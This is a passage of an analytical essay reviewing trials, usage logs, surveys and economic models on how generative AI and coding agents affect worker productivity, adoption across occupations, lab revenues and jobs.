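*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 customer support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant. With it, agents resolved about 15% more issues per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents gained roughly 30–34%, while the most experienced gained little. The assistant seems to have spread the best agents' ways of working to everyone else.

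*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) summarises other early trials. With AI, 758 management consultants did tasks suited to AI about 25% faster, and 4,867 software developers completed 26% more tasks. *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* (Coupé and Wu, 2025) puts the average productivity gain across the early research at 17%. It also reports some evidence that gains are larger in experiments than in studies without random assignment, perhaps because experimenters tend to pick tasks that suit AI.

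Most of these trials used models built before labs bought practice tasks on a large scale, so the models' usefulness in such different jobs probably came from pretraining. The trials are only modest evidence that models are useful across different kinds of work, because an employee was there to make up for whatever the model could not do.

### Whether better models help workers more

Most trials test a single model, so they can't show what happens as models improve. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work either without AI or with one of thirteen models. The tasks imitated their normal work, such as evaluating a vendor's contract or analysing an experiment on customers, and took about 26 minutes on average. Each task paid $15, or $30 if an expert in the field rated the result at least 5 out of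 7.

Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. On a 25-minute task, that saves two minutes after one year and five and a half after three. The calculation appears to include workers without AI and treat them as if they had a model from November 2022. Part of the 8% may therefore come from having any AI at all rather than a newer model.

Merali also reports that AI raised base pay per minute by 81%, but a typical worker probably saved much less time than that figure implies. Average pay per minute depends heavily on the few people who finish very quickly, and the average time was about 26 minutes across all participants and about 25 among those without AI.

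The gains came mostly from analysis and writing tasks, where AI raised earnings, including bonuses, by $1.58 a minute. On tasks that needed several steps in other software, such as making a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the gain was $0.34 a minute and could have been due to chance. Newer models cut the time for analysis and writing by 10.7% a year, compared with an uncertain 4.8% for the software tasks. However, participants could use the models only through a text chat with few tools, so a worker had to make the chart by hand even if the model was capable of making it. An agent that operates the spreadsheet directly might do much better.

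On the analysis and writing tasks, people without AI scored 3.52 on average for quality, and people with AI scored 4.34. Models working alone scored steadily higher as developers used more computing power to train them, and the best scored above 6. But people using the best models scored no higher than people using the weakest ones, because participants improved the weak models' answers and made the strong models' answers worse.

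The workers had little financial reason to aim above a 5, but this can't be the whole explanation, since their average was below 5. Many would probably have earned the bonus by submitting a strong model's answer unchanged, provided they described the task well enough to get that answer. A firm that judged AI by its employees' finished work could therefore see no improvement in quality with each new model, even as the models improved a great deal. Low returns at such a firm would be weak evidence that the models lacked skill.

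### Doing another occupation's work

If AI supplies the skill an occupation requires, people should be able to use it to do jobs they never trained for. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) tested this at a large British company in *The GenAI Wall Effect*. According to Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, the company was the online trading firm IG and the participants were 78 of its employees. Twelve were web analysts who regularly write articles on investing for the firm's website, 26 were marketing specialists who do related work but don't write such articles, and 40 were software developers, data scientists and other technologists.

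Everyone first outlined an article and then wrote it, and the researchers chose at random who could use IG's own AI tool. Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) gives the average scores, out of 5:

| Group | Outline without AI | Outline with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
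| Technologists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.42 |

In outlining, AI shrank the technologists' gap with the web analysts from 0.80 points to 0.07. In writing, the marketing specialists nearly matched the analysts, but the technologists' articles scored about 3.4 with or without AI, which left them about half a point behind. Similarly, Gathmann and Schönberg found that when people change jobs, their skills are more useful in similar work.

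Rand reports that AI cut the average time for outlining from 63 minutes to 23, and for writing from 87 minutes to 22. If the technologists' saving was close to the average, AI helped them write an article of the same quality in about a quarter of the time.

Interviews in *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) suggest why quality didn't improve. The technologists treated the article like technical documentation. They cut the model's marketing language, shortened the text below the length that works best for search engines, and removed the lines inviting readers to act. One data scientist admitted to adding "random stuff" to make the article sound more like marketing, and others pasted in what the model wrote. This work required little skill with AI, which the technologists presumably had, but they lacked the knowledge to tell which parts of the draft were good.

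A better model might not remove this obstacle, because people who can't recognise good work may still spoil it, as Merali's participants did. If a model could write the article as well as a web analyst, the firm would do best to leave its draft unedited, and would then have little reason to involve a technologist. AI might therefore move work between occupations only briefly before it could do that work itself.

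This trial was small, and the researchers designed it in 2024 with models that are now old. Only twelve web analysts took part, some of them without AI, so the small differences between the top scores mean little. The technologists' half-point gap is harder to dismiss, and a larger trial produced a similar result. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports a trial in which 573 consultants did data-science tasks that were outside their skills and that ChatGPT could not solve by itself. Consultants with ChatGPT did better than those without it, but not as well as expert data scientists.

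AI narrows gaps between people more when a task needs little specialized knowledge. Cruces and colleagues gave 1,174 adults in Argentina an email from an imaginary boss and several sources of information, and asked them to diagnose a business problem and propose a solution. People with more education outscored those with less by 0.55 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary) without AI, and by 0.14 with it. The model could supply the writing and reasoning that less educated participants found difficult, and the email and sources contained everything else they needed.

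*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) also found that professionals with AI proposed balanced solutions whatever their background. This fits the outlining result at IG, where people needed to judge an idea rather than carry it out. Both findings suggest that AI will blur the boundaries between occupations in planning and proposing before it does so in finished work.

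### Programmers, from assistants to agents

METR's 2025 trial is the best-known case of AI making people slower. Sixteen experienced developers worked on open-source projects they already knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had forecast a speedup of 20–24% (*From Determinism to Delegation*, 2026). METR (2025) is more confident in the gap between expectation and result than in the slowdown itself, which could plausibly have been as small as 2%. Employees' estimates of how much time AI saves are therefore poor evidence of the actual savings.

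In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 others. They worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports these changes in the time per task:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

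Both later ranges include zero, and METR thinks the true saving was probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting anything that would take him 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Suppose AI halves the time for a third of tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If developers withhold that third, the trial will find no saving.

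Agents also make it harder to measure the time a developer spends on a task, because the developer can do something else while an agent works. METR believes developers are probably faster with AI in 2026 than they were in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence for how much faster.

Microsoft introduced two command-line coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, in early 2026. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) measured the effect on engineers' ordinary work by counting merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a project has accepted. They used the records of engineers who never tried the agents to estimate how many pull requests early adopters would have merged without them. The adopters merged 24% more than this estimate, with a plausible range of 14.5% to 33.7%, and the gain showed no clear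 sign of fading over four months. Microsoft's engineers already had older AI coding tools, so this gain was in addition to any from those tools.

The engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, so adopters may have differed from the others in some other way. Murphy-Hill and colleagues checked for this by testing for a gain as if the agents had arrived in October 2025, and found none. That makes an earlier difference a less likely explanation, but it can't rule out some other shift in the adopters' work that happened to begin in January. Merged code changes may also be smaller than before, or add complexity that someone has to deal with later. The three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub.

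AI agents can also help outside programming. In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025), 2,234 people made advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. Those with an agent made 50% more ads per person, so one person and an agent produced about three-quarters as many as two people. The ads made with an agent had better text but not better images. An employer in advertising could expect a large gain from an agent but would still need someone who can judge images.

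### What a faster task does for a firm

A randomised trial can show that AI made an assigned task faster or better, but the firm's gain also depends on what happens to the work afterwards. At IG, AI saved 105 minutes per article across outlining and writing. If an editor then needed an hour (a hypothetical figure) to repair a technologist's article, only 45 minutes of the saving would remain, and the editor's time might cost more than the technologist's.

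Checking may also get harder as people rely more on agents. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computing students build a website for a game similar to noughts and crosses. They randomly gave each student either an agent that edited the code or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The students with the agent finished faster and more accurately, but did much worse on questions about their own code. When both groups had to add features using only the chatbot, the agent group did little better, even though it started from better code. The agent used GPT-4.1, an old model, but a stronger model that does more of the work would not necessarily help people understand the code any better.

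Whether workers gain lasting skills from using AI seems to depend on their experience. Market Business News' *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* describes a three-month trial with 133 patent lawyers, run by the economist David Autor and six Google researchers. Google paid for the trial. AI improved the lawyers' drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90. When the lawyers later reviewed an application without AI, the gains were concentrated among those with at least seven years' experience, and junior lawyers showed none on average. A firm could get better drafts immediately but have too few people able to check them some years later.

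Work that passes its checks may still be held up at the next stage. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that developers write much more code with AI tools, without a matching increase in the new software they release. Code also has to go through review, testing and decisions about what customers want, and a trial that times only the writing doesn't measure those steps. Such a trial also keeps jobs and teams as they are, but a firm might gain far more by reorganising them, for example by letting marketing staff publish their own articles.

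Experiments that measure business results are rarer. Cruces and colleagues describe one in which Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI assistant for business advice. Revenues and profits did not change significantly on average, but entrepreneurs who had been doing well gained and those who had been doing badly lost. In most trials the researchers choose a task that AI can help with, but these entrepreneurs had to decide what to ask and which advice to follow. Employees and managers face the same decisions when a firm gives them AI without telling them what to use it for.

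## Records of use, company surveys and national statistics

Trials like those at IG and Microsoft measure how AI affects people's work on particular tasks. Usage logs, surveys and national statistics add evidence on how many people use it and for what. They show that use is growing fast, that software work accounts for a much larger share of use than of jobs, and that the effect on national output and employment has been small so far. Either slow adoption or skill confined to the domains AI is trained on could produce this pattern, so the most useful evidence comes from a few comparisons between people who have the same model but use it very differently.

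### What people use AI for

Anthropic's Economic Index matches conversations with its Claude models to tasks in O*NET. In the March edition, computing and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat product (Anthropic, 2026). In the June edition, they made up roughly 30% of Claude use, although computing and mathematical occupations provide only 4% of US jobs (Anthropic, 2026).

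The logs record users' tasks but not their jobs, so they can understate how many people in an occupation use AI. Management tasks accounted for 4% of sessions, but 23% of the Claude users who answered Anthropic's survey said they worked in management. When a manager asks Claude to fix a spreadsheet formula, the session probably counts towards another occupation.

It is harder to tell whether other kinds of work are catching up with software. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of Claude.ai conversations to 19%. Part of that fall came from programmers switching to Claude Code, whose traffic Anthropic counts separately, rather than from a move into new work. Since August 2025, the share of computing tasks had fallen by 18% on Claude.ai and risen by 14% in the separately counted traffic. Between November and February, personal conversations grew from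 35% to 42% of Claude.ai use and coursework shrank from 19% to 12%, so the share for work stayed at about 46%. Almost all the tasks in the February sample had appeared in earlier samples.

Work use of ChatGPT's consumer plans has broadened slowly. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data*, the ten most common work activities made up 56.0% of work messages in early 2025 and 51.1% in the third quarter of 2026, averaged across 74 countries. These figures exclude OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, so a programmer who moves from ChatGPT to Codex drops out of the count.

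Codex is spreading beyond programmers. In OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, the number of weekly users at client companies grew 108-fold in legal jobs between February and the summer of 2026, 41-fold in sales and recruiting, and 5-fold in engineering. OpenAI doesn't give the starting numbers, so these growth rates don't show which jobs added the most users. If 10 lawyers and 100,000 engineers had used Codex in February (invented figures), the same rates would have added 1,070 lawyers and 400,000 engineers. The Next Web reports that non-developers made up roughly 20% of Codex's five million weekly users.

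Many of these new users also ask for technical work. Nearly 75% of the messages that OpenAI's business customers send to agents are about coding or running systems or agents. Almost 60% of designers' messages are about coding. A designer who has an agent build a working web page counts as a non-developer, but the work is programming. Growth in the number of non-technical users is therefore weak evidence that agents have become good at non-technical work.

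People do use chatbots for a wide range of jobs, including other people's. Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, classified more than 800,000 work messages from ChatGPT users in eight office occupations, such as sales, finance and law. Most messages (61.5%) were about generic work such as emails. Another 21.8% were about the user's own occupation and 16.8% were about someone else's, so

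16.8 / (16.8 + 21.8) ≈ 43.5%

of the messages specific to any occupation crossed into another one. Marketing and engineering tasks travelled furthest. A salesperson might analyse customer data, for instance, instead of sending it to an analyst. However, the logs show only that people asked. A log would have recorded even the IG technologists' weaker articles as successful adoption.

Software's lead also depends on the source of the logs. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) matched about 790,000 work-related chats to O*NET tasks, using WildChat, a public collection of conversations with various ChatGPT models. The largest field was the arts rather than computing. WildChat users had free access to a general chatbot, whereas Anthropic has concentrated on coding agents and attracts people who want them, so some of the concentration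 in Anthropic's figures probably reflects its customers more than the limits of its models. In both sets of logs, though, legal work had the lowest use of any office field.

### Work that AI could do but rarely does

If AI's skills are broad but adoption is slow, there should be many tasks that AI could help with but few people use it for. Wan and colleagues looked for such tasks by using a language model to simulate workers with a chatbot. For each task, the simulation listed the steps, the time each would normally take and the time the chatbot would save. They estimate that current models could save substantial time on at least half the tasks in 46.6% of US occupations. Yet Claude use was low for 79.4% of the tasks where they predicted a substantial saving.

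That gap may be less informative than it seems. Anthropic published usage figures for only 17.2% of all tasks, those with at least 15 conversations or five different accounts. If low use roughly means falling below that threshold, about 83% of randomly chosen tasks would also have low use. The tasks the simulation identified as promising would then see only slightly more use than the rest. Either people have barely begun to use AI where it would help, or the simulation is poor at identifying those tasks. Workers might also do the tasks with ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot, and that use wouldn't appear in Claude's logs.

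The simulations suggest why a capable model might go unused. Apart from limits such as the need for physical work, the main obstacles were privacy rules and systems that belong to the employer. For example, a chatbot may be able to summarise a patient's history, but a clinic may forbid staff to paste the history into it, and better training would not change that rule.

Somerstep and colleagues compared use with measured performance. They chose nine occupations that appeared often in their index and generated almost 5,000 workplace scenarios, each with software tools and an answer key. They tested Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, on these scenarios. It averaged 4.08 out of 5 for following the right sequence of steps but made only about 60% of the required software calls correctly. In these occupations, the share of scenarios it completed perfectly exceeded the share based on tasks that people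 commonly brought to a chatbot.

This comparison also favours the slow-adoption account, but only modestly. Kimi wrote the scenarios and simulated the tools and the user, so the test may have been easier than work with real software. Many of the chats came from older and weaker models such as GPT-3.5, which would make use look low relative to what a 2026 model can do. The nine occupations were already common in the index, so the comparison provides little evidence about fields where people rarely try AI.

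Another way to test the link is to see whether use grows fastest where models improve most. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* compares GPT-5.6's gains over GPT-5.5 on different parts of GDPval with changes in how much 19 kinds of department, such as engineering and marketing, relied on frontier models. The correlation was 0.34, so benchmark gains account for about 12% (0.34²) of the variation in growth. With only 19 departments, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.7, so capability may matter a good deal or hardly at all.

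### What the labs earn

Patel's 2025 argument from low revenue has weakened. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, after tripling in 2024 and more than quadrupling in 2025. The writer Benjamin Todd, who scored old AI forecasts in October 2026, put revenue at $100 billion by July, while superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year.

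Annualised revenue scales up revenue from a recent period to a full year, so it exceeds sales over the past year when a company is growing. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or $67 billion a year. The company reported a rate of $81 billion as of the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI calculates its rate differently. Investors who applied Anthropic's method to OpenAI got $70 billion for September, when OpenAI's own figure was about $50 billion, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*.

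The $81 billion and $50 billion add up to roughly $131 billion. If the world's office workers earned $20 trillion a year (a round figure for illustration), that would be about 0.7% of their pay. Patel's comparison with office wages therefore still holds.

But revenue is a poor measure of how much useful work AI does, because it could be low even if AI does a lot. When several companies sell similar models, competition pushes the price towards the cost of running them, which may be far below the wages the models save. If a customer pays $5 for a draft that would have taken $500 of a lawyer's time, the lab records $5 in revenue.

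Rapid growth also does not show that the skill is broad, because software alone could in principle support sales of this size. If the world had 30 million programmers who each cost their employers $50,000 a year (again, round numbers), they would cost $1.5 trillion in total, more than eleven times the two labs' revenue. Sales to accountants, lawyers or engineers who design bridges would be better evidence of breadth than total revenue.

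According to Epoch AI, future revenue growth depends partly on whether each new level of capability starts its own wave of adoption. If it does, revenue could keep rising quickly as long as models improve. If customers are mostly still catching up with what earlier models could do, growth should slow as they finish. Anthropic's growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter, which is still very fast for a company of its size, but one quarter of data isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

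### Why surveys give such different answers

The share of people or firms using AI ranges from under 10% to 75% across surveys. Much of the difference comes from what counts as use. By the Census Bureau's two-week measure, more than 60% of firms in computing and publishing use AI, far above the national figure. Gallup asked US employees in the third quarter of 2026 how often they use AI at work (*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, surveyed nearly 70,000 adults in 62 countries (Nairametrics, *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge*, 2026).

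| Survey | Who | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Adults in most member and G20 countries | Using generative AI at least occasionally, for anything | 60–75% |
| Gallup | US employees | Using AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Census Bureau | US businesses | Using AI in any function in the past two weeks | About 25% |
| Gallup | US employees | Using AI at work daily | 16% |
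| OECD | Adults | Using AI for work daily | Under 10% |

The adoption rate also depends on whether it counts firms or employees. If one firm has 910 employees, nine others have 10 each, and only the large one uses AI, then 10% of firms use AI, but 91% of employees work at a firm that does. This matters because large firms are more likely to use AI. In the OECD's data, adoption among firms with at least 250 employees was 23 percentage points higher than among firms with fewer than 50 in 2023, and 35 points higher in 2025.

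Amodei's example of start-ups adopting Claude Code months before large companies is therefore unusual. Most small businesses are restaurants, builders and shops, and they have no one whose job is to find uses for AI. They can buy the same models as a bank, so the growing gap is some evidence that adoption depends on more than capability. The gap may also reflect the kinds of work that large firms do.

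Companies report far less effect from AI on their results than their use of it might suggest. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not grown. In a 2026 survey of nearly 6,000 executives published by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), 89% saw no effect on productivity. The two results aren't directly comparable, because a company can raise its profit by cancelling a contract with an outside agency without making its own employees more productive.

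Executives might miss a small effect. Suppose that 16% of a firm's employees use AI daily, that they use it for a fifth of their work and that it saves a quarter of the time on that part. The saving for the whole firm is

0.16 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.008,

or 0.8% of working time. Only the 16% comes from a survey, but the example shows how a large gain on a task can become hard to see in a firm's accounts. Part of it may also disappear into longer lunches, better-written emails or time spent checking the output.

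OpenAI's data on its business customers don't show whether using ChatGPT raises a firm's revenue. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn't address the biggest question*, points to a table showing no significant link between a firm's revenue per employee and how heavily its employees use ChatGPT. However, the revenue figures predate that use, so they can only show whether firms with high revenue per employee went on to use AI more. The same measurement after adoption would be much more useful, though firms that adopt AI heavily may also differ from others in ways that affect revenue.

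### Effects on output and productivity

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), four economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, reviewed the national evidence available by about June 2026. They found AI had a large effect on investment, as companies built data centres and filled them with chips. AI has also raised some prices, including those of memory chips, by enough to push up overall inflation. But they judge its effect on productivity to be small so far.

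Building a data centre adds to US output even if nobody ever finds a good use for the models inside, so a rise in national output during a building boom is little evidence that the models have useful skills. If AI is making the rest of the economy more productive, firms there should produce more with the same workers and equipment.

US productivity growth has risen in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues think most of the rise began too early for generative AI to have caused it. That doesn't rule out a more recent contribution from AI. The OECD estimates that adoption to date could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual growth in multifactor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined.

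These assessments are compatible, because the OECD estimates a potential gain that would depend on firms reorganising their work. Even if firms had achieved that gain, it would be hard to detect. An extra 0.4 points a year is substantial, since it would make an economy about 4% larger after a decade, but productivity growth often changes by more than 0.4 points from one year to the next for unrelated reasons.

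Effects should be easier to find inside firms that use AI intensively. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own employer. By August, agents working interactively with staff logged six hours for every hour that employees worked. Anthropic was producing more code per person, closing more sales per salesperson and processing more contracts. The researchers also tracked individual employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new tools.

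This is evidence that AI can help with sales and legal work as well as code, though it comes from a company that sells AI. Customers were also rushing to buy Claude in 2026, so the average salesperson would probably have closed more deals even without its help. And agent hours measure activity rather than useful output, since an agent can spend an hour producing something nobody needs.

Human attention was the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so some built tools to monitor the agents instead. An employer with less skilled staff, or with output that someone has to check line by line, would reach this limit sooner. Adding more agents would then do little for productivity until people could trust more of the work without reading it.

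### Young workers' jobs

Carollo and colleagues also describe the effects on employment as small and somewhat mixed, with some evidence of harm to people early in their careers and to a few narrow occupations. The best-known evidence of such harm is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen analysed records from a large US payroll company. The first version found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly.

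The cause of the decline is disputed because it began around the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when interest rates were also rising and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues addressed this by comparing workers within the same firm at the same time, which removes the effect of any shock that hits the whole firm equally. But a firm that needs to save money may cut junior programmers before junior receptionists for reasons unrelated to AI. The early timing also counts against AI as the cause, because the models of 2023 could do far less of a junior programmer's job than those of 2026.

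Later evidence from heavy users of AI makes an effect on young people's jobs more plausible. Anthropic has been hiring a smaller share of junior people for technical jobs, and its managers increasingly look for judgement and autonomy rather than technical expertise. But one company's hiring can't show that AI reduces the total number of jobs for young people, especially when the company is growing quickly and can attract experienced staff. OpenAI also finds that early-career employees use AI the most at its client companies, so some employers may come to value them for it.

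Even if AI had clearly reduced employment among young programmers, that would be weak evidence that its capabilities spread across the economy. It would show that models can do some junior work in a field where labs have trained them heavily. Similar declines among young workers in purchasing, insurance and human resources would be much stronger evidence that useful skill had spread, provided economists could rule out other causes.

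### Which explanation the records favour

Most of the main facts fit both explanations:

| Fact | If firms are slow to adopt | If skill is confined |
|---|---|---|
| Software dominates agent use | Programmers like new tools and can test the output | Labs have trained models most for software |
| Use by lawyers and salespeople is growing fast from a low base | Other occupations are catching up | Labs are adding training for those occupations |
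| The labs' revenue has more than tripled in a year | Customers are catching up with what models can do | Customers are paying for a few very valuable uses |
| National productivity has barely responded | Firms haven't reorganised around AI | AI helps with too little of the economy's work |

The main argument for patience comes from history. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) recounts the economic historian Paul David's 1990 study of why factories gained so little at first from electricity. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove all its machines. Many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and left everything else where it was. The big gains came when owners gave machines their own small motors, because they could then arrange the factory around the order of the work instead of the source of power. These changes took decades to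 spread, partly because owners had to pay to redesign their plants.

An office that uses a chatbot to write the same weekly report faster is like the factory with one large motor. It might gain more by having an agent monitor the figures and alert someone when they change, so that nobody needs the report. But this would mean changing several people's jobs and deciding who is responsible for errors.

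Reorganising work around AI can make measured productivity fall at first, a pattern that Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson named the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit a year. If it assigns five of them to redesign the work, it sells 95 units and its measured productivity falls by 5%. The redesign is valuable, but the statistics don't count it as output. If the firm later sells 110 units with the same 100 employees, measured productivity rises to 10% above its starting level. The statistics may then overstate the gain from AI, because they leave out the earlier investment that helped to produce it.

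The J-curve explains how a useful technology can have disappointing early results, but a useless one would have them too. Applying it to AI therefore requires evidence that firms are investing in new ways of working and that these eventually improve results. Johnston and colleagues add that AI might spread faster than electricity did, since trying a new digital process is much cheaper than rebuilding a factory. If results were still poor after many firms had reorganised, the comparison with electricity would no longer be a good explanation.

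Their data on Codex provide a more direct test. OpenAI's employees and its customers can use much the same agent, so a large difference between them would have to come mostly from something other than the model. These were the results in June 2026:

| Users | Share who used Codex in the past four weeks | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Staff at client organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
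| OpenAI staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

Legal staff offer the clearest comparison between OpenAI and its client organisations. In January, OpenAI's legal and recruiting teams hardly used Codex. By early April, it produced about 20% of their output tokens across Codex and ChatGPT, and within another month about 75%. At client organisations in June, Codex produced only 1.9% of the average legal user's tokens across the two products.

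OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, so a better model may have contributed to the sudden rise. But clients' lawyers could use that model too, and their use stayed low. OpenAI's lawyers also had training sessions, unlimited use and colleagues who build the product. This difference is the best evidence in the usage records that habits, limited permissions and a lack of support hold back adoption in a field outside software.

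Higher token use at OpenAI doesn't show that its clients' lawyers were missing out on equally good legal work. OpenAI's staff were strongly encouraged to use their own product, and tokens measure how much text a model writes, which is a poor guide to its quality. The median legal employee at OpenAI generated 13 times as many tokens in June as in November, but that doesn't mean they did 13 times as much legal work. The comparison would be far stronger if independent lawyers had judged the work, or if the team had closed more cases with the same number of people.

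A similar gap has opened among client companies. OpenAI ranks them by output tokens per active user and calls the top tenth "frontier firms". In January these firms generated 2.6 times as many tokens per user as firms in the middle of the ranking, and by June 8.3 times as many. This definition guarantees a gap, but it doesn't explain why the gap tripled. Since both groups could buy the same models, the change suggests that some firms are learning to use agents much faster than others. But heavy users also tend to do different work. The gap was largest in information and technology, at 11.7 times, and smallest in manufacturing, at 5.3.

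Individuals seem to need time to learn as well. On Claude.ai, people who had signed up at least six months earlier had a success rate about 4 percentage points higher than newer users, after Anthropic adjusted for the task, the model and the country. Anthropic used Claude to judge which conversations succeeded. The earlier group also presumably excludes people who found Claude useless and stopped using it. But if practice explains part of the difference, the same model will become more useful as its users gain experience.

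These records also contain evidence that gains stay confined to the domains a model is trained on. OpenAI says agents came late to general office work because tasks there often provide little context and lack clear ways to check the result, which closely resembles Patel's account of grindable work. The company credits recent progress partly to reinforcement learning and to targeted efforts to do better on evaluations such as GDPval. If skill in software had carried over easily to office work, OpenAI would have had less need to target office work separately. If gains are confined in this way, the usage data reflect how quickly labs extend their training as well as how quickly customers adopt the results.

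The records therefore give some support to both explanations. Lawyers at client companies use agents far less than OpenAI's lawyers do, which is hard to explain by the model's skill alone. But people outside software who use agents ask mostly for technical work. Slow adoption alone doesn't explain this well, because a marketing team that was merely late to adopt agents should eventually use them mostly for marketing.

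The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey proposes a bottleneck that could remain even if models became broadly skilled and firms adopted them quickly. In *How Progress Ends* (2025), he argues that long-run growth depends on exploring new ideas as well as exploiting known ones efficiently. Large organisations are good at exploiting known ideas, but exploring new ones takes many independent people and firms that are free to try things incumbents would reject. On this view, a company that uses AI to process insurance claims more cheaply makes a real but one-time gain. Lasting growth would need new products and industries, and a few dominant companies could use AI to protect their position instead of developing new products.

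Frey's argument is about what happens after AI has become useful, so it can't explain why a law firm uses agents less than OpenAI's lawyers do. By Frey's reasoning, growth might stay modest even if surveys showed near-universal adoption, as long as existing firms only cut the cost of existing work. A better sign of economic transformation would be a rise in the number of new firms selling things that were previously impossible or too expensive.

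## Economic models of narrow and broad capability

Several economists have modelled how AI could change output, and in most of their models, extending AI to more kinds of work eventually adds far more to output than improving it at work it already does well. How much more depends on how well the economy can get by without the tasks AI cannot do, and economists know much less about this than about benchmark scores.

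### Adding up the savings on each task

The simplest calculation comes from Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. He uses Hulten's theorem, a result about how an improvement in one part of an economy adds to the whole:

productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks.

Acemoglu put the share at 4.6%. He assumed that AI could affect about a fifth of tasks, but that firms would find it profitable to use on only 23% of those within ten years. With an average saving of 14.4%, the gain is

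0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066,

or 0.66% over the whole decade. A cost saving cannot exceed 100%, so even if AI did these tasks for nothing, the formula would give a gain of only 4.6%. A much larger forecast needs a larger share of tasks.

Recent evidence supports a larger share, at least for what models could do. Wan and colleagues estimate that models could save substantial time on at least half the tasks in 46.6% of US occupations. If all occupations count equally, the share is at least 0.466 × 0.5 = 23.3%. With that share and Acemoglu's cost saving, productivity would rise by 3.4% over ten years. If the saving also doubled, the gain would be 6.7%, or about 0.65 percentage points a year. That is close to the 0.7 points that Aghion and Bunel calculated in 2024 after questioning some of Acemoglu's empirical choices.

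However, Claude use was low for 79.4% of the tasks with a predicted saving. Counting only the other 20.6% lowers the share to about 4.8%, almost the same as Acemoglu's. The match is partly luck, because both of Wan and colleagues' figures are rough, but the drop shows how much the forecast depends on whether one counts all the tasks AI could help with or only those where people already use it.

The formula leaves out new products and faster research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* calls research the most important omission, and argues that productivity growth could double if more fields came to rely on deep learning for their advances. The formula also treats each task's share of the economy as fixed. This is reasonable for small savings, but when some tasks become almost free, the remaining ones become more valuable.

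### Why the remaining tasks hold back output

Economists use the term "weak links" for tasks that limit the whole economy. The idea goes back to Michael Kremer in 1993 and Charles Jones in 2011, and Aghion, Jones and Jones applied it to AI in 2019. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert.

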